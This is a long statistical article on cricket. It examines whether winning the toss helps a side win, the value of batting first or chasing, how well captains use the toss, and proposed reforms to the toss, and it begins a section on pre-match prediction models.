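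## Does winning the toss help a side win?

The toss is easier to study than home advantage, which researchers have to separate from the strength of the home side. Because the toss is random, strong and weak sides win the choice of batting or fielding first equally often in the long run. Over enough matches, winners and losers of the toss should therefore be alike in everything else, and any lasting gap between their results must come from the toss. This makes it a natural experiment, in which chance sorts the sides into two groups much as a scientist would in a trial.

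Here, the toss effect means the win rate of sides that won the toss minus the win rate of sides that lost it. There are good reasons to expect it to be positive. Aziz (2022) argues in *How to make the toss fair in cricket?* that pitch wear and evening dew can both make the toss unfair.

But the toss gives a captain only a choice, and captains can choose badly. Write A for the gap in win rate between the better option and the worse one, and c for the share of captains who pick the better one. Then

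toss effect = (2c − 1) × A

If batting or bowling first, whichever is better, raises a side's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, and 59% of captains choose correctly, winning the toss raises that chance by only 1.8 points. If captains choose no better than at random, winning the toss gives no advantage, however much the conditions favour one choice.

The toss works as a randomised experiment only if analysts compare all toss winners with all toss losers. *To Bat or Not to Bat* (Dawson, Morley and colleagues, 2009) splits the results by what the winner chose, and that choice is not random because captains consider the conditions and their own strengths.

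### Is the coin fair?

In the largest recent study, *Asymmetry in Cricket* (2023), Lal, Willis and colleagues first checked whether any kind of side won the toss suspiciously often.

| Group | Tosses won | Share | Chance of a gap this big with a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home sides | 3,240 of 6,377 | 50.8% | 20% |
| Winners of their previous toss | 17,189 of 34,283 | 50.1% | 61% |
| Lower-ranked sides | 2,001 of 4,054 | 49.4% | 42% |
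| Sides sharing a nationality with at least two of the three umpires | 2,075 of 4,044 | 51.3% | 10% |

None of these gaps is remarkable, though the last is slightly troubling. *Fairly Random* (2018), by Sood and Willis, two of the same researchers, covers 2,965 internationals in which all the umpires came from the home country, which was normal until 1992. Home sides won 51.9% of those tosses, and a fair coin would produce a gap at least that big just under 4% of the time.

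Even if home sides did have a slight edge at the toss, it would hardly affect the results. Home sides win more matches anyway, so extra toss wins for them would make the toss look more useful than it is. If r is the share of tosses that home sides win,

upward bias = (2r − 1) × (home win rate − away win rate)

If r is 50.8% and home sides win 20 percentage points more often than visitors, the bias is 0.3 points. If r is 51.9%, the bias is 0.8 points.

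### The effect in 35,357 matches

Lal and colleagues collected the results of men's and women's matches up to June 2020 from ESPNcricinfo. Besides Tests, ODIs and T20s, they included first-class matches, which are mostly domestic games lasting several days. Toss winners won 39.2% of the 35,357 matches and lost 37.4%, a toss effect of 1.8 percentage points. The rest were draws or ties. Toss winners won 51.2% of the matches that had a winner.

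They estimated the same effect with a regression on a dataset that has one row for each side in each match:

Y = α + τZ + γ + δ + ψ + ε

Y is 1 if the side won, 0.5 if it drew and 0 if it lost, and Z is 1 if it won the toss and 0 if it didn't. The toss effect is τ. Both sides get 0.5 for a draw, so draws cancel out. The terms γ, δ and ψ adjust for the team, the period and the format, α is a constant, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain.

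Winning the toss helps a side slightly on average. With Z alone, τ is 1.8 points, with a standard error of 0.5 and a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 2.8. Adding the other terms lowers τ only to 1.7, as we would expect from a fair coin, which doesn't favour particular teams or periods.

The average combines formats in which the toss could matter for different reasons. The intervals below are approximations based on the number of matches and the share drawn.

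| Matches | Number | Toss effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 2,782 | 4.7 | 1.6 to 7.8 |
| First-class | 17,796 | 2.3 | 1.2 to 3.4 |
| ODIs | 6,520 | 0.3 | −2.1 to 2.7 |
| T20s | 8,259 | 0.9 | −1.3 to 3.1 |
| ODIs and T20s by day | 11,223 | −0.2 | −2.1 to 1.7 |
| ODIs and T20s, day-night | 3,556 | 3.3 | 0.0 to 6.6 |

First-class matches make up half of the sample and account for about two-thirds of the overall effect, so the figure of 1.8 is weak evidence of how much the toss matters in the IPL or a World Cup.

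The effect is largest in the longest matches, which fits the idea that pitch wear makes the toss valuable. Lal and colleagues give the Test figure as 4.9 in their summary and 4.7 in their detailed results, but the difference is trivial compared with the three-point margin of error. Their Test category also seems to include some matches that weren't official Tests. Arab News' *Why winning toss of coin still necessary in Test matches* (2023) counts only 2,502 men's Tests up to April 2023, and women have played far too few to account for the rest of the sample.

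In limited-overs matches, the effect of winning the toss is close to zero by day and 3.3 points in day-night matches, where dew and floodlights can make conditions different for the two sides. Lal and colleagues therefore suggest that cricket should avoid day-night ODIs. The evidence for such a big change is thin, because the day-night effect is only just distinguishable from zero, and luck alone would produce a gap at least this big between day and day-night matches about 7% of the time.

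The toss effect varied less by continent than many cricket followers would expect. It was 3.0 points in Oceania, 2.8 in Asia, 1.1 in Europe and roughly zero in Africa. The gap between Oceania and Africa is about two standard errors, which isn't surprising for the largest gap among five continents. These are averages across whole continents, so a few grounds with unusual pitches could have much larger effects.

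### Has the toss become more important in Tests?

The most striking result in the study is for recent Tests:

| Period | Tests | Toss effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1851–1900 | 60 | 6.7 |
| 1901–50 | 276 | 9.1 |
| 1951–80 | 618 | 4.5 |
| 1981–90 | 350 | 4.9 |
| 1991–2000 | 486 | −1.9 |
| 2001–10 | 545 | 0.0 |
| 2011–20 | 447 | 14.5 |

After two decades at about zero, the effect jumped to 14.5 points. To see how much of this could be luck, give the toss winner 1 for a win, −1 for a defeat and 0 for a draw. The average of these scores is the toss effect, and its standard error is roughly

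√(share of matches with a winner ÷ number of matches)

About 20% of recent Tests have been draws, so for 447 matches

√(0.8 ÷ 447) = 0.042, and 1.96 × 0.042 = 0.083

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 6 to 23 points. If the toss made no difference, a result this far from zero would occur only about once in 1,600 tries. But Lal and colleagues report 55 estimates for subgroups, including periods, formats, continents and months of the English season. Even with that many chances, luck alone would produce at least one result this extreme only about 3% of the time, so the toss probably did help in Tests in that decade.

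It is less certain that the toss helped more than usual in the latest decade. The toss effect across all earlier Tests was 2.8 points, and the estimate for the latest decade is 2.6 standard errors higher. By chance alone, at least one of the seven periods would stand out this much about 7% of the time. The true effect is also likely to be smaller than the estimate, as with Chennai's home record.

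Counts by the statistician Ric Finlay, reported in the July 2018 article *Adam Gilchrist warns against scrapping the coin toss in Tests*, show that the jump came in the previous five years. The toss effect was about 5 points in all Tests since 2000, 7 points over the previous ten years and 13 over the previous five, so it must have been close to zero in the first half of that ten-year period. These are largely the same matches that Lal and colleagues used, so the counts don't confirm their result independently.

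Toss winners won 42% of Tests over ten years and 47% over the last five, while toss losers won 35% and 34%. The shortage of draws in modern Tests, which the article gives as the main reason for the toss winners' rise, can't be the whole explanation, because fewer draws should mean more wins for both sides.

More recent matches are a better test. Bandyopadhyay and Mukherjee list the toss and the result of each match in two cycles of the World Test Championship.

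| Period | Toss winner won | Toss winner lost | Drawn | Toss effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 to June 2023 | 33 | 25 | 12 | 11 |
| June 2023 to early December 2024 | 27 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| Both | 60 | 52 | 15 | 6 |

Neither cycle has enough matches to show whether the previous decade's pattern continued, though the first looks like a continuation and the second like a return to normal. Together they give an effect of 6 points with an interval from about −10 to 23, which is compatible with 14.5, the long-run 4.7 and zero. Distinguishing an effect of 14.5 from one of 4.7 with the usual 80% power would take about 650 new Tests, or roughly 15 years of cricket.

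Bandyopadhyay and Mukherjee report strong evidence that the toss mattered between June 2017 and June 2021, when toss winners won 71 Tests and lost 54. They give a p-value of 0.002, meaning luck alone would produce a gap at least this big only 0.2% of the time. With each match counted once, that probability is about 15%.

Almost half of the surplus also comes from Pakistan's home Tests, where toss winners won nine and lost one. Elsewhere they won 62 and lost 53, and in Australia they lost more often than they won. There is about a one in six chance that at least one of the nine host countries would have a record as lopsided as Pakistan's by luck.

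### Why an earlier study found a larger effect

Sood and Willis reported an overall toss effect of 2.8 points in *How much does the toss really matter?* (2016) and quoted it again in *Why replacing the toss with an auction is the fair thing* (2021). Their data differed from those in the later study by Lal and colleagues mainly by including domestic one-day matches, which the later study excluded because their records are less reliable.

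| Toss effect, in points | Sood and Willis | Lal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All matches | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Tests and first-class | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| T20s | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| One-day matches | 3.3, with domestic matches | 0.3, ODIs only |
| Rain-adjusted one-day matches | 5.4, with domestic matches | −2.4, ODIs only |

The two studies' results are almost identical for long matches and close for T20s. Both found that toss winners and toss losers won ODIs at about the same rate, so Sood and Willis's figure of 3.3 must come from domestic one-day cricket. The later study didn't examine those matches, so it doesn't show that this effect was false.

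Two other findings from the earlier study are less certain. One was that the toss matters more when rain shortens a match and officials reset the target with the Duckworth–Lewis method, a formula that allows for the overs and wickets a side has left. Sood and Willis took this as a sign that the formula was biased. In the later study, toss winners did slightly worse than toss losers in rain-adjusted ODIs, but there were only 333 such matches, and the interval runs from about −13 to 8 points. The later study did not confirm the finding, though a sample that small could easily have missed a real effect.

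Sood and Willis also found that the toss mattered most between closely matched sides, as any small advantage should. But when Lal and colleagues split Tests and ODIs by the gap between the sides' official ratings, the toss effect in close matches was within about one point of the effect in uneven ones in both formats. Again the samples were small, and the standard error of the comparison for Tests is nearly five points.

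Results for individual months in England were just as unstable. In the 2016 article, toss winners in April lost nearly 5% more often than they won, and Sood and Willis suggested that this might encourage visiting captains to field first. In the later study, the deficit was 2.4 points, well within the range expected from chance over 544 matches.

### Smaller studies of ODIs and England's Tests

De Silva and Swartz (1998), in *Winning the Coin Toss and the Home Team Advantage*, analysed 427 ODIs from the 1990s. They compared how each of nine countries did after winning the toss and after losing it. They used four statistical methods, some of which adjusted for the strength of the opposition, and found no clear benefit for any country. Their table implies that toss winners won about 205 of the 419 matches that weren't ties, or 49%.

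De Silva and Swartz concluded that the toss has no impact on who wins, but their sample is too small to establish that. It gives a toss effect of −2 percentage points, with an interval from about −12 to 7. In the same matches, they estimated that playing at home raises an evenly matched side's chance of winning from 50% to 63%. An effect of that size shows up clearly in 419 matches, so if the toss helps in ODIs, it must help much less than playing at home.

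For Tests, Borooah (2023), in *Chance and Cricketing Outcomes*, gives the record of England's men from 1877 to March 2021:

| England | Tests | Won | Lost | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Won the toss | 506 | 191 | 136 | 179 |
| Lost the toss | 528 | 186 | 172 | 170 |

The same figures can make the toss look important or trivial. Borooah's comparison of wins with defeats makes the effect look large, since England won 1.40 times as often as it lost after winning the toss, but only 1.08 times as often after losing it. The effect looks tiny when Borooah calculates that winning the toss raises England's chance of victory from 36% to 37%.

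The second comparison understates the effect of the toss in two ways. First, the 36% is England's record in all Tests, including those in which it won the toss, so the comparison shows only about half the gap between winning the toss and losing it. Second, the comparison leaves out defeats. After winning the toss, England won 2.5 percentage points more often and lost 5.7 points less often.

Counting both sides in each match solves the problem. Toss winners won 363 of these Tests (England's 191 and its opponents' 172) and toss losers won 322. The toss effect is

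(363 − 322) ÷ 1,034 = 4.0 points

with an interval from about −1 to 9. That is close to the 4.7 points that Lal and colleagues found for all Tests, although England's matches make up a large part of their data too.

### How a short run misleads

In the first 40 matches of the 2023 ODI World Cup, toss winners won only 13, or 32.5%. That was the lowest share in any of the 13 men's ODI World Cups. Taken at face value, this is a toss effect of −35 percentage points, which would mean that winning the toss seriously hurt a side's chances.

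A fair coin would give 13 or fewer heads in 40 tosses about 2% of the time, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because people noticed this tournament for being so unusual. If all 13 World Cups had 40 matches and the toss never mattered, the chance that at least one would produce a share this low is about 22%. Two years earlier, toss winners had won about two-thirds of matches at the T20 World Cup, the highest share in any edition. Dew may have contributed to that result, but anyone who looked only at these two tournaments would greatly overestimate how much the toss matters.

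Luck adds to the problem, because strong and weak sides win the toss equally often over thousands of matches but may not in one tournament. England played very badly at the 2023 World Cup but won six of its first eight tosses. It lost five of those six matches, so its poor form accounted for five of the 27 defeats suffered by toss winners.

India had the opposite experience in 2025. According to Guinness World Records' *Most consecutive international cricket tosses lost*, it lost 15 tosses in a row across the three formats but won 12 of the matches. The probability of losing any particular 15 tosses is 1 in 32,768. India's results in those matches reflect the strength of its team and provide almost no evidence about the effect of the toss.

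### What is the toss worth to a forecaster?

A toss effect of 1.8 percentage points is the difference between a side's chance of winning the match if it wins the toss and its chance if it loses the toss. The toss therefore shifts each side's pre-toss chance by only 0.9 points, up for the side that wins it and down for the other. In an even match, the side that wins the toss goes from 50% to 50.9%.

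That is rarely enough to change a pick. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that one side's chance of winning varies evenly between 30% and 70%. The toss changes the favourite only if the weaker side wins it and that side's chance was less than 0.9 percentage points below 50% beforehand. This happens in about one match in 44. The new favourite is then barely ahead, so using the toss adds about one correct pick in every 5,000 matches.

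The table repeats the calculation for larger effects, counting a draw as half a win. The last column shows how much using the true toss effect improves a forecaster's Brier score.

| Toss effect (points) | Toss winner's chance in an even match | Picks that change | Gain in accuracy (points) | Gain in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8, all matches | 50.9% | 2% | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| 3.3, day-night limited-overs | 51.7% | 4% | 0.07 | 0.0003 |
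| 4.7, all Tests | 52.4% | 6% | 0.14 | 0.0006 |
| 14.5, Tests of 2011–20 | 57.3% | 18% | 1.3 | 0.0053 |

Only the last of these would make a noticeable difference, and it is the least certain estimate. For Tests, a sensible forecaster would use an estimate between the long-run effect and the recent one.

Home advantage usually outweighs the toss in Tests. Rajesh, in *Numbers Game*, gives the records of home and away sides that won the toss in eight host countries between 2001 and 2015. After winning the toss, home sides won 133 Tests and lost 57, while visiting sides won 72 and lost 126. Leaving out draws, the home side won 70% of the time when it won the toss and 64% when it lost the toss. New Zealand was the only one of the eight countries where the side that won more often depended on who had won the toss, and only 31 Tests there had a winner.

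Giving the toss too much weight can also make a forecast worse. Bandyopadhyay and Mukherjee's model gives the toss winner a bonus of up to 8.4 rating points, depending on how well toss winners have done in the host country. In Pakistan, where they had done best, the bonus was 4.8 points, enough to give the toss winner about a 56% chance against an equal side. In England it was 0.6 points, which gives about a 51% chance.

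Bandyopadhyay and Mukherjee shrank the home and toss effects together to a tenth of the size estimated from the training data, because the full-sized effects made forecasts worse. Without either effect, the average Brier score over the two championship cycles was 0.1856. Adding the shrunken effects improved it to 0.1837, while the full-sized ones worsened it to 0.2144. Even the small improvement is slightly overstated, since they chose the amount of shrinkage using the same two cycles.

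Gamblers may sometimes make the same mistake. NDTV's *Luck vs Skill* reports that English betting odds give a side at least 10 percentage points more chance of winning an IPL match once it has won the toss. If losing the toss lowers a side's chance by as much, the odds imply a toss effect of at least 20 points, compared with 0.9 in T20s generally. Nagpal and colleagues found no clear sign of any toss effect in the IPL's first fifteen seasons. If the odds did move that far, sides that lost the toss would usually be the better bet.

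## Is it better to bat first or second, and do captains choose well?

A small toss effect could mean that the batting order hardly matters, or that it matters a lot and captains often choose wrongly. To tell these apart, let B be the win rate of the side batting first minus that of the side batting second, if two equal sides played in the same conditions many times. Over many matches,

advantage of batting first = average of B
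value of a perfect choice = average of |B|
toss effect = average of B when the toss winner bats and −B when the toss winner fields

where |B| is the size of B without its sign. Suppose batting first is worth 10 percentage points in half of all matches and fielding first is worth 10 points in the other half. The average advantage of batting first is then zero, but a captain who always chose correctly would gain 10 points from winning the toss. The more often captains choose wrongly, the smaller the toss effect.

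### Why captains' choices are not an experiment

The toss is random, but the winner's choice to bat or field depends on the pitch, the weather and the two teams, all of which can also affect the result. Comparing toss winners who batted with those who fielded therefore causes post-treatment bias, which comes from grouping cases by something that happened after the random draw.

Suppose the batting order makes no difference, but strong sides always choose to bat and weak sides always choose to field. If strong sides beat weak ones 60% of the time, toss winners who bat will win 60% of their matches and toss winners who field will win 40%. Batting first would appear to raise a side's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, even though the whole gap comes from the strength of the teams.

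The same problem affects the most striking split in the large toss study by Lal and colleagues. Of the toss winners, 56.5% chose to bat. They won 38.1% of their matches and lost 37.9%, a gain of 0.2 points. Those who chose to field won 40.8% and lost 36.9%, a gain of 3.9 points. Weighting each gain by how often captains made that choice gives the overall toss effect:

0.565 × 0.2 + 0.435 × 3.9 = 0.1 + 1.7 = 1.8

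Matches in which the toss winner fielded therefore account for 94% of the effect. The gap between 0.2 and 3.9 is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. But it doesn't show that the captains who batted should have fielded. Cricket's traditional advice is to bat if in doubt, so captains who field may more often have a good reason, while those who bat include many who saw little difference between the options. Stronger sides may also have fielded more often.

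The toss gives a simple but possibly misleading estimate of what batting first is worth. Toss winners batted first 6.5 percentage points more often than if the order had been random, and won 0.9 percentage points more often than an even share. Dividing 0.9 by 6.5 suggests that batting first raises a side's chance of winning by about 14 percentage points.

This calculation, called an instrumental-variables estimate, assumes that winning the toss never makes a side field when it would otherwise have batted. Lal and colleagues point out that this is false in cricket. When both captains want to field, the one who wins the toss fields and the other has to bat. The calculation then credits batting with wins that came from fielding.

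The error can be large enough to reverse the answer. Suppose the two captains in each match would always have made the same choice. The coin would then decide the order at random within each group of matches, so 0.2 and 3.9 would be the true gains from batting and fielding in the two groups. The average advantage of batting first would be

0.565 × 0.2 − 0.435 × 3.9 = −1.6

Batting first would be a slight disadvantage overall, even though the division makes it look like a huge advantage.

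### Day-night matches

*To Bat or Not to Bat* reports almost the opposite result for day-night ODIs from 1979 to 2005. Winning the toss and batting raised the probability of winning by 31%, while winning it and bowling gave no advantage. If the 31% is a relative increase, a side's chance of winning would rise from 50% to about 65%, which is as large as the highest national estimate of home advantage in ODIs.

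The two studies cover very different matches. Only a tenth of those in Lal and colleagues' study are day-night limited-overs matches. Fielding first could therefore help in the sample as a whole while batting first helps in day-night ODIs, where the side batting second usually bats under floodlights. McGinn (2013), in *The effect of batting during the evening in cricket*, compared the change in scoring between innings in day-night matches with the change in other matches. Batting in the evening lowered scoring by an estimated 0.2 runs an over, or 10 runs over a full 50-over innings, and sides also lost more wickets. This supports the idea that batting first was an advantage, though 10 runs seem too few to explain a jump from 50% to 65%.

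Post-treatment bias could explain some of the rest. *To Bat or Not to Bat* adjusts for home advantage and the relative quality of the teams, which removes much of the problem in the example of strong and weak sides, but it cannot adjust for what captains saw on the day. Captains may have chosen to bat first mainly when they expected batting to become harder, and to field first mainly when they expected dew.

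### Do one-day captains choose well?

We can test captains' judgement without knowing which choice was right, by comparing what the two captains in a match would do if they won the toss. If a side does better by batting first, its opponents do better by preventing that, so they should want to bat first too. Two captains who read the conditions correctly should therefore make the same choice. If one would bat and the other would field, they both want the same side to bat first, and one of them is wrong.

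Because the toss is random, researchers can test whether captains agree on who should bat first by comparing a side's choices when it wins the toss with its opponents' choices when they win it. If a side bats first after 70% of the tosses it wins and its opponents bat first after 40% of theirs, both captains must want the same side to bat first in at least 30% of matches. Bhaskar (2009), in *Rational Adversaries?*, found that one-day sides often agreed on who should bat first, and that poor choices reduced their chance of winning. According to PitchVision's *Are you sure skipper?*, toss winners in the daytime one-day internationals Bhaskar studied won 44% of matches when they batted first and about 50% when they bowled first.

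The results are less dramatic in a larger set of ODIs. Offsetting Behaviour's *irrational expectations in cricket* (2012), a post on a New Zealand economics blog, covers about 2,240 matches between the top eight teams. Toss winners won 51.9% of matches when they fielded first and 48.8% when they batted first. If captains chose well, both figures should be above 50%, but a gap this large between the two would occur by luck about one time in seven.

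New Zealand's record in the same data is much stranger. The team won 36 of 127 matches (28%) when it chose to bat, but 64 of 135 (47%) when its opponents made it bat. That gap is over three standard errors, so luck is a poor explanation. Its captains may have misjudged the conditions. New Zealand may also have preferred to bat in years when its team was weak, in which case the poor record would be weak evidence that choosing to bat was a mistake.

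The same blog later looked at 1,294 ODIs from 2002 to 2014. Sides batting second won 53% of them and toss winners won 51%, which is weak evidence that captains would have done better by fielding first every time. The two figures can differ only because of matches in which the toss winner batted, and if that was about half of them, the two-point difference is only one standard error.

Offsetting Behaviour (2014) also describes a stronger test, in which researchers used the first 647 matches to build a model of when each side should bat first, then applied it to the other 647. Sides won more often than predicted when their captain's choice matched the model's and less often when it didn't. The model didn't account for the pitch or the weather, so captains should have been able to choose better than it did. Together with Bhaskar's results, this is good evidence that captains in that period wasted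 some of the value of winning the toss, although the post doesn't estimate how much.

It suggests two reasons. Captains may think about their own strengths and ignore their opponents'. A side that is good at chasing (batting second to reach a known target) should still bat first if its opponents are much worse at chasing than at setting a target. Captains may also notice that sides with high first-innings scores usually win, and conclude that they should bat first on an easy pitch. But an easy pitch helps both sides, so a high score is a good sign for the side batting first mainly when it has batted better than expected for the conditions.

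Small samples can make captains look worse than they are. CRICKETher's *How Much Of An Advantage Is Winning The Toss?* (2022) found that toss winners won only 45% of a set of women's ODIs. England won 12 of the 26 matches in which they won the toss and 13 of the 19 in which they lost it. Even that gap is only about one and a half standard errors, and an overall rate of 45% would be clearly different from 50% only after about 380 matches.

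Captains' choices are harder to judge in Tests. ESPNcricinfo's *Is it worth considering dropping the toss in Test cricket?* reports 401 wins and 388 defeats for toss winners since 1990, and cites the England analyst Nathan Leamon's argument that captains often fail to use the toss properly. But the record would look the same if captains chose well and batting first or second made little difference. Captains do seem to rely less on habit than they once did. Lal and colleagues report that before 1950 more than 90% of toss winners in Tests chose to bat, compared with about two-thirds in the last two decades of their data.

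### Chasing and dew in T20

In T20 cricket, the side batting second knows how many runs it needs, so it can decide how much risk to take. In the evening it may also benefit from dew, which hampers the bowlers and helps the ball skid onto the bat. The side batting first may get a fresher pitch.

The 2021 T20 World Cup made many people think that chasing was decisive. Sides batting second won 29 of 45 matches, or 64%. According to an analysis in The Conversation, the chance of 29 or more such wins would be about 4% if the batting order made no difference. Counting equally lopsided results in favour of batting first raises that to about 7%.

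A statistical model was then used to adjust for the ground, the time of day and the teams' rankings. For an average match at the tournament, it gave the team batting second an estimated 60% chance of winning, with a 95% interval from 48% to 71%. Chasing could therefore have been a large advantage or no advantage.

Much of the pattern came from Dubai, where chasing sides won 10 of 11 matches in this count (Aziz gives 12 of 13). At the other three grounds they won 19 of 34, or 56%. If dew was the main cause, we might expect results to differ between afternoon and evening matches. The model showed no significant difference, but 45 matches are too few to rule one out.

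The IPL has more matches, and chasing sides have usually done well there. ESPNcricinfo compared the first 50 matches of 2025 with those of 2024, and the cricket site Mr Cricket UAE gave figures for 2016 and the first 47 matches of 2026. The figures exclude matches without a result and one decided by a Super Over.

| IPL season | Chasing side won | Chasing side lost | Share won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
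| 2016 | 41 | 19 | 68% | 57–80% |
| 2024, first 50 matches | 27 | 23 | 54% | 40–68% |
| 2025, first 50 matches | 27 | 21 | 56% | 42–70% |
| 2026, first 47 matches | 30 | 16 | 65% | 51–79% |

Over the three recent seasons, chasing sides won 84 of 144 matches, or 58%, with an interval from 50% to 66%. If the true rate is close to 58%, knowing the batting order would improve a forecaster's Brier score by 0.08² = 0.0064, four times as much as knowing which IPL side is at home. A forecaster could use this information only after the toss, and should probably assume a smaller advantage because the interval extends down to 50%.

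Dew doesn't explain all of this. By the time of Mr Cricket UAE's count in 2026, chasing sides had won all nine day games, but at night, when dew should have helped them most, they had won 21 and lost 16. They won only five of 12 day games in 2025, so luck probably explains much of the perfect record.

Dew also varies by ground and month. myKhel reported that it often helped chasing sides in Mumbai and Kolkata in 2026. In Ahmedabad it helped them early in the season but often did not appear later, when the pitches slowed and sides batting first defended large totals. A model that treats every evening match the same would miss this variation.

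Before the 2025 season, the Indian board decided to let the side bowling second replace its ball after 11 overs, mainly to counter dew. Wisden's *The new two-ball rule aims to solve a problem that doesn't exist* argued that the figures didn't show that chasing sides dominated. Chasing sides won 56% of the early matches that season and 54% the year before. With so few matches, the rule could have helped the bowlers quite a lot without a clear effect on the results.

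### Habit and criticism

T20 captains now strongly prefer to field first. Good Areas' *Why teams win the toss and bowl in T20* found that toss winners had batted first only 37% of the time since the start of 2023, although sides batting first won just over 47% of matches. In the Caribbean Premier League, toss winners fielded first 85% of the time, even though batting first and batting second were almost equally successful.

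Captains need not choose to field at the same rate that chasing sides win, though Good Areas sees a disconnect between these figures. If chasing gave a side a 53% chance of winning every match, the best choice would be to field every time. Captains also kept fielding in 2022, when sides batting first won more often. That is better evidence of habit, but they could not have known beforehand how the year would turn out.

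Early results can be misleading, as they were in the 2025 IPL. NDTV's *IPL 2025 Trends And Patterns* reported that captains had chosen to field in 22 of the first 25 matches although chasing had been no advantage. But from the 24th match to the 50th, chasing sides won 17 and lost eight, according to ESPNcricinfo. A captain who switched to batting first because of the early results would have done so at the wrong time.

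Results in 2026 seem to support fielding first. Mr Cricket UAE's *Teams with most wins after losing the toss this season* (2026) reported that toss winners had won 33 of the 54 matches in which they fielded first and 34 of 65 (52%) overall, so they had won only one of the 11 in which they batted first. Eleven matches are very few, and the captains who batted may have faced unusual conditions or had weaker teams. Toss winners' overall win rate was barely above half, even though chasing sides had done well.

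T20 captains used to prefer batting first. *Managerial Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Sacheti, Gregory-Smith and Paton, 2016) covers all 301 T20 internationals with a winner between February 2005 and May 2013. Captains who won the toss chose to bat 57% of the time, although sides batting first won only 49.8% of matches. Toss winners won 51.7% of matches when they batted first and 51.2% when they fielded first. After allowing for team strength and home advantage, neither choice had a significant effect on the result.

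Sacheti and colleagues suggest that captains feared criticism. Commentators have traditionally favoured batting first and blamed captains who fielded and lost. In their model, a captain wants to win but, if the expected criticism is strong enough, will bat even when fielding is slightly better. The share of captains who chose to bat rose from 49% in the first 100 matches to more than 60% later, as T20 internationals attracted more attention.

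The rise fits the theory but is only weak evidence for it, as Sacheti and colleagues acknowledge. The difference could be luck, and captains lost little by batting if the two choices were about equally good. Captains' preferences also changed soon afterwards. Good Areas found that 2013 was the last year in which T20 captains batted more often than they fielded, and ESPNcricinfo dates IPL captains' consistent preference for chasing to 2014. Pressure from commentators could still explain captains' choices, but only if the commentators changed their minds too.

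### Fairer ways to start a match

The simplest reform would be to decide by coin toss which side bats first. This would stop captains from making bad choices, but one side would still get the worse conditions. Researchers would benefit more than players, because they could measure the advantage of batting first directly if the order were random.

Sood and Willis proposed replacing the toss with an auction in ESPNcricinfo in 2021. Each captain would bid runs to add to the other side's total, and the higher bidder would choose whether to bat or field. If one captain thought the choice was worth 20 runs and the other thought it was worth 12, the first might bid 15 and expect to gain five. Lal and colleagues suggest letting captains inspect the pitch before they bid, and using a coin toss to settle equal bids.

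Aziz objects that auctions favour aggressive bidders and expose them to the winner's curse, the tendency for the highest bidder to have overestimated the prize. Aziz's alternative, Toss, Propose and Choose, keeps the coin toss. The captain who loses the toss estimates how many runs the better option is worth, and the winner then chooses either that option or the worse one with that many extra runs.

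In Aziz's example, Australia wins the toss against New Zealand, whose captain thinks bowling first is worth 50 runs. Australia can bowl first and give New Zealand 50 runs, or bat first and receive 50. New Zealand's captain should be equally happy with either, like a child who cuts a cake and lets another child pick a slice. But the toss would still matter if the captain's estimate was wrong. If bowling first was worth only 30 runs, Australia could bat first and come out 20 runs ahead.

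The case for both methods rests on reasoning rather than match results. English county cricket did test a different reform. From 2016 to 2019, the visiting captain in the County Championship, a first-class competition, could choose to bowl first without a toss. If he declined, the captains tossed as usual. The aim was to stop home sides from preparing pitches that helped seam bowlers too much early in the match.

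According to Essex Cricket's *Toss changes retained for 2017*, 85% of matches in the first season reached the fourth day, up from 74% the year before, and spinners bowled 10,094 overs, up from 8,643. Visiting captains declined the option in 50 of the 72 matches in the top division. The increases in four-day matches and spin bowling looked like a success, but comparing two seasons cannot separate the rule's effect from changes in the weather or the players.

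The improvement didn't last. ESPNcricinfo's *Uncontested toss set to be scrapped in bid for better county pitches* reported that average runs per wicket fell in both divisions after the first year. Wisden says the ECB brought back the compulsory toss for 2020 because the rule wasn't having the desired effect. In 2018, the ICC's cricket committee had already considered giving visiting sides the choice in Tests, but decided to keep the toss.

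Jewell, Reade and Singleton (2021), in *It's Just Not Cricket*, found no evidence that the county rule had reduced home advantage or made matches longer. Results did become more predictable once the toss was decided. We would expect this if visitors declined to bowl mainly when batting first was clearly better, because the home captain would usually want to bat too and the coin would decide which side got the advantage. The reform removed the toss from matches in which visitors wanted to bowl, but winning the toss probably mattered more in the matches that still had one.

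## How well do models predict cricket winners before play begins?

Home advantage, the toss and the batting order each move a side's chance of winning a T20 match by less than ten percentage points. The strength of the two teams should matter more, so most prediction models estimate it from past performances and add details such as the venue. In T20 leagues, the more believable models pick the winner before play begins in about 55% to 64% of matches.

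### From match records to a forecast

*Winner prediction in an ongoing one day international cricket match* started with 2,240 ODI matches and kept 1,359, leaving out ties, matches shortened by rain and matches involving smaller cricketing countries. Excluding rain-shortened matches probably makes the test slightly easier than real forecasting, since nobody knows the day before whether a match will be shortened.

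The next step is to calculate features, the numbers that describe each match to the model. The ODI study gives every batter a value:

batting value = batting average × strike rate

A batter's value is their average (runs per dismissal) multiplied by their strike rate (runs per 100 balls), so a batter who averages 40 at a strike rate of 90 is worth 3,600. Bowlers are valued in a similar way, and a team's strength is the sum of its eleven players' values. A batter with no record gets a default average of 25 and a strike rate of 80. The study calculated these values from only its 760 training matches, so the results of the matches used for testing could not influence them.

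A classifier then turns the features into a forecast. Logistic regression adds them up:

ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

Here p is a side's chance of winning, the x's are the features, and the β's are the weights that best fit past results. The Bradley–Terry model is a logistic regression whose features are which teams are playing and which one is at home.

Naive Bayes also adds up evidence, but it works out the weight of each feature separately:

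ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] = ln(prior odds) + Σ ln[f(xᵢ if the side wins) ÷ f(xᵢ if it loses)]

where f is how common a value of the feature is among past winners or losers. If two features measure nearly the same thing, naive Bayes counts the evidence twice. Suppose a good run rate and a good win record each point to a 60% chance, which is odds of 1.5, and they overlap completely. Naive Bayes multiplies the odds to get 2.25, or a 69% chance. The pick is still right as often, so accuracy doesn't reveal the mistake, but the probability is too high.

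More flexible classifiers can find features that matter only in combination. A decision tree splits matches with a series of yes-or-no questions. A random forest averages many trees built on random samples of the data, and gradient boosting adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones. K-nearest neighbours (KNN) finds the most similar past matches and predicts their more common result.

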